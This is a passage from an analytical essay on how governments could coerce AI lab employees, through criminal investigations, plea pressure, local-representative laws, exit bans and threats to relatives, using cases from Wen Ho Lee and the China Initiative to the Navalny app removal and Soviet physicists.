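Suppose FBI agents search the home of one of Larkfield's filter engineers. A judge needed only probable cause to issue the warrant. The agents take her phone, her computers and her husband's laptop, and may keep them for months. She needs a lawyer that day, and a federal case that goes to trial can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more. Larkfield can hardly leave someone suspected of theft in charge of the surveillance filter, so it puts her on leave. An official who wanted her away from the filter would then have succeeded without a prosecutor filing a charge.

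An employee under investigation may not find out for years whether she will be charged. Prosecutors usually have five years from an alleged offense to charge it, and they don't have to tell a suspect that they are no longer pursuing the case.

If prosecutors charge an employee, a judge decides whether she can go home before the trial. Release often comes with conditions, such as giving up her passport, and a foreign engineer with family abroad is more likely to stay in jail because she might flee. Prosecutors can then offer a plea deal. In fiscal year 2022, about nine in ten federal defendants pleaded guilty, and fewer than one in a hundred were acquitted at trial.

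Even an innocent person may have good reason to accept a plea deal. Suppose an engineer puts her chance of conviction at trial at one in four and expects four years in prison if she loses. That averages out to 12 months in prison, and she would also have to pay legal fees. If prosecutors offer to drop all but one minor count and recommend probation, the deal looks good by comparison. But if she isn't a citizen, even a minor fraud conviction could get her deported.

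Prosecutors routinely press suspects to plead guilty and cooperate, and without that pressure they would convict far fewer gang leaders and corrupt executives. The danger for a lab is that an official with even a weak case against an engineer could hint that it would be dropped if she became more helpful to a government customer. US law would give her only narrow remedies for a retaliatory prosecution.

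### The offenses that fit AI work

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for one count | Prosecutors' discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control breach | Willfully releasing controlled technology without a license, abroad or to a foreign person in the US | 20 years, $1 million | Wide, because it is often unclear what the rules cover |
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret, knowing or intending that it would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years, $5 million | Narrow |
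| Theft of trade secrets | Taking a secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing or intending that it would injure the owner | 10 years, $250,000 | Moderate, because the owner's evidence matters |
| False statement | A knowing lie about something that matters to a federal agency's work | 5 years, $250,000 | Wide |
| Computer misuse | Entering a system or file without permission, or damaging a system | 1 to 10 years for most first offenses | Narrower since 2021 |

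Prosecutors also charge wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison and covers almost any scheme that uses a phone or the internet to get money or property by deceit.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic shows how quickly an official can create a new export violation. While the order was in force, an American engineer who let a Canadian colleague log in to Mythos could have faced prosecution for something that had been routine the day before. She could have argued that using a model is not an export. Prosecutors would also have had to show that she knew her conduct was unlawful, but the letter's threat of criminal penalties would have helped them.

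A false-statement charge doesn't require any other crime. If an engineer has talked to a reporter about a government contract, and she panics and denies it when an agent asks her at her front door, the lie may be a felony even if the conversation was lawful. People who might tell outsiders about a broken red line are especially exposed to this risk. They can avoid it by declining to answer until they have a lawyer.

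A lab has more influence over a trade-secret case, because prosecutors need its help to show what was secret and how it was protected. Larkfield could probably end the case by saying that it authorized the engineer to copy the file, but if its leaders want her gone, their evidence could help convict her. An employee who copies documents to show a regulator that the lab has broken a red line may look like a thief to investigators, although the requirement of economic benefit should make her hard to convict.

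The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime and created a separate offense of economic espionage. Economic espionage is harder to prove because it requires a link to a foreign government, and prosecutors need approval from senior officials in Washington before they charge it. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study that classified defendants by their names in court records, found that people of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of those charged under the act in 1997–2009 and 52 percent afterward. The rise could reflect more theft for China, more suspicion of Chinese Americans, or both.

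The Supreme Court narrowed the computer-misuse law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a license-plate database, and the Court held that someone who is allowed to open a file doesn't commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason. A Larkfield analyst who reads usage logs to check for surveillance is therefore safe from the charge if reading them is part of her job. She could be charged if she borrows a colleague's password to see logs that are closed to her.

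### Wen Ho Lee

The case of Wen Ho Lee shows how much pressure prosecutors can apply to someone who did break the rules. Lee, an American born in Taiwan, worked on nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos, and the FBI suspected him of passing a warhead design to China. In March 1999 agents falsely told him he had failed a polygraph and reminded him that the government had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had refused to confess to spying. Los Alamos fired him the next day.

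In December 1999, prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, which he had copied onto an unsecure computer and portable tapes. They never charged him with giving secrets to China. According to his memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, 39 of the counts carried life sentences. The government held him in solitary confinement without bail for nine months. In August 2000, the lead FBI agent admitted that he had given incorrect testimony at Lee's bail hearing.

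On September 13, 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to 278 days, roughly the time he had already served. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports that Parker told him "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee" for the unfair way he was detained, and said that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case* reports that President Clinton found it hard to see how a man could be a terrible risk one day and get a plea deal for a far lesser offense the next.

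FBI director Louis Freeh defended the deal in *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh*, arguing that it gave the government a way to find out what had happened to the codes Lee had copied. This was a real security need, because several tapes were missing, though Lee said he had destroyed them. But it doesn't explain dozens of potential life sentences, except as a way of making him talk. Lee later received $1.6 million from the government and several news organizations in a civil suit, according to ASEE Prism (2022).

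### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a program to counter economic espionage and other threats from China. *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* justifies the program mainly by stating that about 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 percent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures describe cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so they are weak evidence of how much theft China was behind. The program did prosecute real spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation.

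The department never defined what made something a China Initiative case, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database. In findings published in December 2021, they counted 77 cases with 148 individual defendants. About 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or been convicted, partly because some, such as alleged hackers in China, were beyond the reach of American courts. Only a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had increasingly turned to "research integrity" cases, mostly against academics who had not told a funding agency about their ties to China.

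Many of the cases against academics failed. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the Asian American advocacy group APA Justice, reproduces a Law360 count of cases against 24 academics and government scientists, nine of which had ended in acquittal or dismissal. The group also noticed that the Justice Department had removed dismissed cases from its public list without explanation. In July 2021 prosecutors abruptly dropped charges against five visiting scientists accused of hiding Chinese military service on their visa applications. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that some people inside the FBI had doubted that the scientists broke the law.

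Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and an American citizen, was the best-known defendant. Agents arrested him on January 14, 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding ties to China in a grant application. They charged him with wire fraud, making a false statement and failing to report a foreign bank account (Yu, 2024). Chen was jailed for half a day and fought the charges for a year, while MIT put him on paid leave and moved his postdoctoral researchers elsewhere, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. MIT paid for his defense. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022, after the Energy Department told them that its application form had not required him to disclose those ties.

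Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, had less help from his employer. Prosecutors charged him in February 2020 with defrauding NASA by concealing his work at a university in Beijing. The University of Tennessee suspended him and later fired him, and he spent more than a year under house arrest. At his trial, an FBI agent conceded that he had used false information in the investigation and that agents had tried to recruit Hu as a spy for the United States. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had meant to cheat NASA. The University of Tennessee eventually gave him his job back.

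Prosecutors indicted Franklin (Feng) Tao in August 2019 for hiding an appointment in China from the University of Kansas, where he worked, and from the agencies that funded his chemistry research. A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022, but the trial judge threw out three of them. The university had already fired Tao by July 2024, when an appeals court reversed the fourth conviction 2–1 because his omission had not mattered to any funding decision.

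The case against Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, came before the initiative and was probably the worst of the four. In May 2015 armed agents arrested him at home in front of his wife and daughters. The government accused him of sending China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making thin superconducting films. He faced up to 80 years in prison. But the emails prosecutors relied on described other technology, and they dropped the case that September after physicists explained this to them. Gorski and Toomey (2021), lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents Xi, use these cases to argue that prosecutors treated employment disputes and scientific misunderstandings as crimes, and that this did great harm to the defendants' families.

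Some academics prosecuted under the initiative were guilty. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese heritage, of lying to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment program. But Andrew Lelling, the federal prosecutor in Boston whose office charged both Lieber and Chen, later said the initiative had lost its focus and that the department should avoid needlessly chilling scientific collaboration.

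The Justice Department dropped the name "China Initiative" on February 23, 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said his review had found no sign that prejudice had influenced decisions to prosecute. But he thought that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He also wanted a broader strategy that covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. A year later, the law firm Dechert found that prosecutors were still vigorously pursuing cases linked to China (*A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative's "Death" May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, 2023).

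Conservatives have tried to bring the program back. *DOJ Emboldens China by Ending Initiative* (Ellis, 2023), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that advocacy groups and the media had misrepresented a successful program and that ending it encouraged Chinese theft. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237–180 for a bill to create a similar initiative, but the Senate did not pass it. The failed cases also harmed security. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem*, a former White House official in charge of research security writes that China has used them to drive a wedge between the US government and Asian American scientists.

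### Measuring the fear

Prosecutors charged a few dozen academics, which could have frightened thousands of others. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for this chilling effect in *Caught in the crossfire* by tracking scientists' movements and surveying those who stayed.

The migration study used a database of more than 200 million papers. It identified scientists of Chinese descent by surname and counted them as leaving if they began publishing from an American institution and later gave only foreign addresses. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a summary of the research, reports that 19,955 of these scientists left between 2010 and 2021. Annual departures rose from 900 to 2,621 over the period, including a 75 percent increase after the China Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent.

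The initiative may have caused less of that increase than the figure suggests, because departures were already rising quickly. An earlier version of the paper, by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), lists 370 people who moved to China in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, which is growth of about 14 percent a year before 2018 and 12 percent a year afterward. The pandemic may have hidden an effect by making travel harder, but better jobs in China would have drawn some people home even without the initiative.

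The survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, is better evidence of fear. Seventy-two percent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Yet 89 percent of all respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

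These percentages are probably too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest, circulated the survey through professional associations, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this and respondents' wish to give an expected answer would exaggerate the effect. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. The initiative was only one source of fear, since 65 percent of respondents gave anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67 percent who named government investigations.

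There is also some evidence of changed behavior. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American academic medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. After the investigations began, life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had harmed their research. Two had lost their funding for several years.

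The survey's most common fear was making a mistake on a form, which applies less to lab employees because most of them don't apply for federal grants. That could change if labs adopt government-assisted vetting, because an engineer with forty former classmates in Beijing might worry about leaving one off her questionnaire. An honest mistake isn't a crime, but Hu needed a trial and a judge's ruling to establish that he had not meant to deceive anyone.

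### Linwei Ding

Some lab employees do steal from their employers. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes insider theft as one part of a Chinese espionage effort that also includes hacking and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. The clearest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen Google hired in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers.

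Ding began copying confidential files in the spring of 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he took 1,255 documents, totaling some 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Meanwhile he was dealing with one Chinese startup and setting up his own. The Justice Department alleged that he also prepared an application to a government-backed talent program in Shanghai, in which he promised that his product would help China match international levels of computing power.

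In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on August 20. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for its government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023, when he had already finished uploading the files, Ding hoped "to make money off the Chinese government" (the judge's words, quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

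Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google lost nothing and that he never used the documents to build a product. He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions, which don't require a jury, on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

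This was ordinary enforcement, prompted by Ding's own conduct. Google cooperated with investigators, and nobody wanted the company to change a policy. An engineer who could copy files unnoticed for a year might also be able to copy a model's weights, so a lab that treated all investigations of its staff as political would be putting its own safety commitments at risk. But even in this well-founded case, prosecutors added charges they could not prove, which raised Ding's maximum sentence from 70 years to 175. A defendant has to take that higher maximum into account when deciding whether to plead guilty.

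### Joseph Nacchio

No prosecutor is known to have charged a lab employee in order to make a lab drop a red line, although police in other countries have arrested technology staff over their employers' decisions. The closest American precedent may be the case of Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest and says the government prosecuted him because he refused to help with surveillance.

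Nacchio says that in February 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) asked Qwest for help that he thought was illegal. He refused, and by his account the agency then withheld large contracts it had led him to expect. His lawyer said in 2006 that he had also refused to hand over customers' call records after the September 11 attacks, because the NSA had no court order.

In December 2005 prosecutors charged Nacchio with 42 counts of insider trading. They alleged that he sold more than $100 million of Qwest shares in the first half of 2001 while hiding from investors that he knew the company was likely to miss its revenue targets. Nacchio replied that he had been optimistic about Qwest because he expected secret government contracts. The trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence for this claim. In April 2007 the jury acquitted him on 23 counts and convicted him on 19, which covered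 $52 million of sales in April and May 2001. He received a six-year sentence, which a judge later cut by two months.

In 2008, a panel of the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness. But the panel agreed that the classified evidence was no defense, since an executive who has both good and bad secret news may not trade on either. In 2009, the full court voted 5–4 to restore the convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

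The courts established that Nacchio had traded illegally, but they did not decide whether the NSA withheld contracts to punish him or whether his refusal influenced the decision to prosecute. The NSA's account is still largely secret. His claim about the contracts is plausible, but prosecutors would probably have charged him even if he had cooperated with the NSA. Qwest had misreported billions of dollars in revenue, other Qwest executives also faced charges, and the Justice Department was pursuing the heads of Enron and WorldCom over accounting scandals at the same time.

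His case is still a warning to a lab's leaders. An official who wants leverage over a chief executive can use a real crime the executive has committed. If the executive's dispute with the government involves classified work, a judge may also keep much of the evidence about that dispute from the jury. Insider trading will become a bigger risk for Anthropic's staff once its shares trade publicly, because many employees will know about new models and government contracts before investors do.

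## Local staff, exit bans and relatives

Nacchio himself had refused the NSA, but a government can also threaten an employee who had no part in her company's decision, as long as its police can reach her and her bosses care what happens to her. If Larkfield opened a sales office in a foreign capital, its manager could not switch off the surveillance filter or copy the weights, so she would not be on the list of 34 key persons. But if the police there jailed her, Larkfield's chief executive, who has the power to drop the red line, might do so to get her released.

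An engineer who is threatened herself weighs *q × L* against *V* and may decide to take the risk. A chief executive who holds out when the office manager is threatened is risking someone else's freedom, which many decent people would refuse to do. A company may therefore give in to a threat against its staff sooner than the staff themselves would.

### The Navalny app

Russia held parliamentary elections from September 17 to 19, 2021, while Alexei Navalny, the country's best-known opposition politician, was in prison. His team had a phone app that told voters in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party, United Russia. Meduza's *'We know this stuff is complicated, but'* (2021) reports that political scientists Mikhail Turchenko and Grigorii Golosov estimated that this tactic, called smart voting, could improve an endorsed candidate's result in the big cities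 by 5 to 6 percent.

Officials began with regulatory orders. On August 19 the internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, told Apple and Google to remove the app because of its links to Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, which a court had banned as extremist. Both companies left it up. A Moscow court then ordered Google and its Russian rival Yandex to stop showing search results for "smart voting", because a little-known company had registered the phrase as a trademark that summer. Yandex obeyed and Google did not, according to Fortune (2021).

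Armed police appeared at Google's Moscow office on September 14. Two days later Roskomnadzor threatened Google and Apple with large fines, and both had to send representatives to a commission of the upper house of parliament. Digital Watch's *Apple and Google meet with Russian legislators over Navalny's app* notes that Google's representative did not have power of attorney, which limited what legislators could do with that person. The same day Vasily Piskarev, who headed a parliamentary committee on foreign interference, said the companies' staff could face criminal charges if Navalny's app stayed up. *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021) cites the state news agency for his statement, so the threat was public.

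Agents made a more direct threat in private. They went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, hoping that the guards and other guests would protect her, but the same agents came to her room and told her the deadline still applied. Google officials believed they were from the FSB, Russia's main security service. Business Insider's *Putin's agents reportedly threatened a top Google executive in Moscow* (2022) takes this account from the Washington Post. The Post also reported, without giving details, that Apple's main representative in Moscow had been threatened.

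By 8 a.m. on September 17, the first day of voting, both companies had blocked the app in Russia, according to TASS's *'Step in the right direction'*. Apple told Navalny's team that the app contained illegal content. It also withdrew Private Relay, a new privacy feature, from Russian users. The next day Google blocked smart-voting videos on YouTube.

The story of the home visit comes from anonymous sources and was published six months later. When the Post asked, Apple declined to comment and Google did not answer directly. But other evidence supports the main point. Piskarev had spoken on the record, and within a day of the removal, sources told the New York Times that officials had named specific Google employees they would prosecute. Google told its staff in an email that it had "resisted this position for as long as possible" and that nothing mattered more than their safety.

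Money may also have played a part. *Sideswiped* (Feldstein and Weiss 2021) argued that neither company was willing to leave a profitable market. That explains why they still had staff in Moscow to threaten, but not why they gave in when they did. Google had ignored the regulator for four weeks and the court for two, and it gave in the morning after the agents came to the hotel.

Many Google employees were angry. One image on an internal message board carried the slogan "Putin the user first", according to BusinessLIVE's *Staff revolt as Google pulls voting app for Russia's opposition leader* (2021). Navalny urged employees of the two companies not to put up with "the cowardice of their bosses" (Good Morning America, 2021). Keeping a colleague out of a Russian prison is hard to call cowardice, but the concession gave the Kremlin nearly everything it wanted. Google restored the app after the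 election and Apple did so in April 2022, 9to5Mac reports, but an app for choosing candidates is of little use once the polls close. A safety commitment can fail in the same way. If a government needs a surveillance filter off only for one week of protests, it gets what it wants even if the lab turns the filter back on afterward.

Google moved most of its Russian staff abroad in the spring of 2022, many of them to Dubai. ITPro's *Google Russia files for bankruptcy, ends operations in the country* dates the start of the transfers to the invasion of Ukraine in February, while OODA Loop dates it to after a court froze the company's bank account in late March. On both accounts, Russia had by then turned from Google's staff to its money, which it could also reach.

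### India and Brazil

On the evening of May 24, 2021, officers from Delhi's antiterrorism police went to Twitter's offices with television crews. The offices were empty because of the pandemic, and the officers had come only to deliver a notice about a warning label, according to *Indian Police Visit Twitter Offices as Modi Goes on Pandemic Offense* (Yasir and Schmall, 2021). Twitter had labeled a post by a ruling party spokesman "manipulated media". The police said they needed to find out who should receive the notice because the replies from Twitter's head in India had been "very ambiguous", DW's *India* (2021) reports.

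Twitter publicly complained of intimidation and, in the same statement, asked for three more months to comply with India's new social media rules (Phartiyal, 2021). The technology ministry replied that the staff of every technology company were safe in India and told Twitter to obey the law. In June 2021, police in another state summoned Twitter's India head, Manish Maheshwari, over a video that users had shared. A court quashed the summons in July, and in August Twitter gave him a job in the United States.

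Brazilian police went further on March 1, 2016, when they arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice president for Latin America, at his home in São Paulo. A judge investigating drug traffickers had ordered Facebook to hand over messages from WhatsApp, which it owns. He fined Facebook 50,000 reais a day (about $13,000), raised the fine to a million, and finally ordered Dzodan's arrest for obstructing the investigation. Facebook said WhatsApp kept messages only until it had delivered them. The free-speech group Article 19 called the arrest disproportionate but accepted that the judge might have followed due process (*Brazil*, 2016). An appeals judge freed Dzodan the next day and called his detention "unlawful coercion" (Naharnet's *Facebook Executive Released in Brazil after WhatsApp Data Access Row*).

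X, formerly Twitter, tried removing its local staff. In August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the company to block certain accounts. According to a document that X published, he threatened its legal representative, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, with arrest and a daily fine of 20,000 reais, or about $3,650 (TechSpot (2024)). On August 17, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office but would keep the service running (Sousa (2024), *Elon Musk's X is closing Brazil operations amid legal showdown*).

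That left Moraes with nobody to arrest, but on August 30 he blocked the site, which had about 20 million users in Brazil. He did so partly because X lacked the local representative that Brazilian law requires of foreign companies. On September 20 X gave Conceição her old job back, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension*. X also blocked the accounts and paid $5.2 million in fines, and the court let it return in October.

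| Case | Threat to staff | Company's response | What protected the staff or the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Russia, 2021 | Prison for its top local executive | Removed the app in about a day | A hotel room, which failed |
| Apple, Russia, 2021 | Reported threat to its main representative | Removed the app the same morning | Nothing known |
| Twitter, India, 2021 | Police visit and a later summons | Protested, asked for more time to obey new rules | Empty offices, a court, then a transfer abroad |
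| Facebook, Brazil, 2016 | A night in jail for a vice president | Handed over no messages | No stored messages, and a quick appeal |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Threat to arrest its representative | Closed its office, then complied after about five weeks | Closing the office protected staff but not the policy |

Facebook did best because it could not produce the messages, whatever happened to Dzodan. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, this is a low *γ*, the chance that the target can comply. But the pressure continued, and two months later the same judge had WhatsApp blocked across Brazil for about a day, until a higher court intervened. Dzodan also had an appeals judge who would act overnight, which the Google executive in Moscow did not. Preparation seems to have mattered less than the courts and the technology, though five such different cases can't settle it. Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared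 India with Thailand and found that India had more power over platforms because of its market size and the reach of its laws.

### Laws that require a local representative

X's attempt to leave failed partly because of a local-representative law, a kind of law that many countries have adopted. It requires a foreign company to appoint someone in the country to receive court orders and answer for the company. Germany had an early one, for hate speech complaints. By July 2021, Brazil, India, Turkey, Vietnam, Pakistan and Poland had passed or were considering similar rules, according to WILMap (2021). Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, a free-expression group, called them "hostage-taking laws", a phrase that Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms* helped spread.

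India's 2021 rules require large platforms to appoint a senior employee living in India as chief compliance officer, who can be personally liable if the company fails in its duties. Turkey relied more on financial pressure, and PBS reports that companies there complied only after fines and threats to their advertising income. Two months before the Navalny affair, Russia adopted a law requiring large foreign platforms to set up local entities. It then ordered 13 of the biggest technology companies to keep employees in the country, which exposed those employees to arrest for their employers' actions, according to the Post's reporting in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2022).

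Governments can reasonably reply that a company that earns money from a country's citizens should answer to its courts, and that a judge can't enforce an order against a company with no address there. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that the Brazilian ruling that let X return made compliance a matter of national sovereignty. Andrei Klimov, the Russian senator who chaired the hearing with Apple and Google, similarly said that everyone in Russia must obey its constitution and laws. American courts also expect foreign companies to obey them, and can jail a person for contempt.

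Klimov and the Brazilian court relied on the same principle, but the institutions behind them were very different. X could argue its case in Brazil and appeal, whereas Google's executive got a deadline from men who would not say where they worked. Even a fair court can choose whom to punish. Fining the company or blocking its service acts against the party that disobeyed. Jailing a sales manager who can't change the policy pressures her employer through her, so even if the order is lawful, it is leverage under the test for separating enforcement from leverage.

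AI labs already come under one law of this kind. The European Union's AI Act requires a provider based outside the Union to appoint an authorized representative there before it offers a general-purpose model, with some exceptions for open models. The representative can be an outside firm, and it must resign if it believes the lab is breaking the rules. Fines fall on the lab. Such a representative gives a government much less leverage over the lab than an employee who is personally named on the compliance form. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced offices in India, where the terms for social media companies are harsher. A lab could copy the European arrangement wherever local law allows it.

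### China's controls on AI staff

A government can also restrict its own citizens through exit bans, which are orders or practices that stop a person from leaving a country. China has for years imposed them on dissidents, debtors and some foreigners. It now has published rules that could cover AI researchers, and reporters have described stricter practices that aren't in any published rule.

The main published text is a set of State Council regulations on leaving and entering the country, released in July 2026 and in force since September 15. Officials can stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken the rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that may endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Someone who commits illegal acts abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. The State Council says the regulations are meant to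 protect sovereignty, security and development, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Separate rules on investment abroad, in force since July 1, restrict companies from sending technical staff to other countries in connection with prohibited exports, according to a translation quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

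Everything else comes from reporters' unnamed sources. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model startled American labs, the company's staff reportedly began handing in their passports. The formal reason was that their work might involve state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang were also warning AI leaders against trips to the United States, though there was no formal ban (Nover, 2025). In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that China had long required this of academics and managers of state companies, but that extending it to private firms was new.

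Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the controls had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for a short trip. Two of its sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The requirement is not a total ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction (黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*).

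If these reports are right, the practice goes well beyond the published rules. Under the rules, a restriction requires some kind of violation, whereas the reported approvals depend on what a person knows and where she works. The reports come from different months and are consistent with each other, but nobody has published a list of names or an order that a restricted engineer could challenge. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases will show outsiders how China uses the regulations.

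Beijing has understandable fears. Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for about $2 billion, but Chinese officials made it undo the deal and barred the founders from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials also worried the United States might detain an AI executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Canada's arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in December 2018 is a precedent of sorts. China detained two Canadians days later and freed them within hours of her release in 2021. The United States makes people with security clearances report private trips abroad.

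None of the reports describes Beijing using travel permission to make a lab drop a safety commitment. DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. If an engineer there objected to dropping them, an official who must approve her every trip could refuse permission, and she couldn't leave for a job abroad. If her husband and daughter need permission too, the family can't easily leave one at a time. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, said that with talent "carrots are more important than sticks". The controls may also drive away engineers early in their careers, who can leave before anyone considers them important.

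### Pyotr Kapitsa and Andrei Sakharov

The Soviet Union tried both kinds of control on its physicists. Pyotr Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge with Ernest Rutherford since 1921 and ran a laboratory the university had built for him. He visited the Soviet Union most summers. In the autumn of 1934 Soviet officials refused to let him leave again, saying the country needed its scientists. His wife, Anna, went back to England to look after their two young sons.

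Rutherford campaigned unsuccessfully for Kapitsa's return, then helped arrange the sale of the laboratory's equipment to Moscow for £30,000. Anna and the boys joined Kapitsa there in 1936. At first the exit ban got the Soviet government what it wanted, because Kapitsa was soon doing some of the best work of his life, including the discovery of superfluidity, for which he later won a Nobel Prize.

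The Soviet exit ban on the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa did not make him obedient. After the secret police arrested his fellow physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin and, a year later, secured Landau's release by vouching for him. In 1945 Kapitsa quarreled with Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the atomic bomb project, and left the project. Kapitsa lost his institute the next year and worked in a shed at his country house until after Stalin's death. Officials did not let him travel to the West again until 1965.

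Soviet officials found it harder to control Andrei Sakharov through his work because he had already given it up. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, then became the country's leading campaigner for human rights. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, officials sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He kept writing, and his wife, Yelena Bonner, carried his statements to Moscow.

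The authorities also had power over Sakharov's relatives. They refused to let his stepson's wife, Liza Alexeyeva, join her husband in the United States until Sakharov and Bonner had been on hunger strike for 17 days in late 1981. In 1984 a court convicted Bonner of slandering the Soviet system and confined her to Gorky as well, which cut Sakharov's main link to the outside world. She had a serious heart condition and wanted treatment abroad, so he went on hunger strike again, and hospital staff force-fed him.

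In July 1985 Andrei Sakharov wrote to Mikhail Gorbachev asking that his wife, Yelena Bonner, be allowed to travel, and said that he wished to end his public activity except in exceptional cases. He made this offer at least partly because of her health, after exile and force-feeding had failed to bring it about. Bonner went to the United States that winter for heart surgery, after promising not to talk to the press. Sakharov was free by the end of 1986 and went straight back to politics.

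Both men were famous enough that the Soviet state had reasons not to destroy them, and Kapitsa could write to Stalin and expect someone to read the letter. An ordinary engineer at an AI company has neither advantage, so these cases probably exaggerate how long most people could resist. They are more useful for what they suggest about relatives. *L* in the engineer's condition includes harm to anyone she loves, and a person who would accept great harm to herself may give in much sooner when the harm falls on them.

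### Relatives of staff who work abroad

An engineer who has left a country may still have parents there. Threatening relatives at home is among the easiest methods of transnational repression, the term researchers use for what governments do across borders to silence or control people abroad. Freedom House, an American research group, counted 1,219 physical incidents by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, such as killings, abductions and unlawful deportations. It attributed 272 of them to China, more than to any other government. The count leaves out threats to relatives, which are surely far more common but rarely reach a court or a newspaper, since the family may suffer more if anyone talks.

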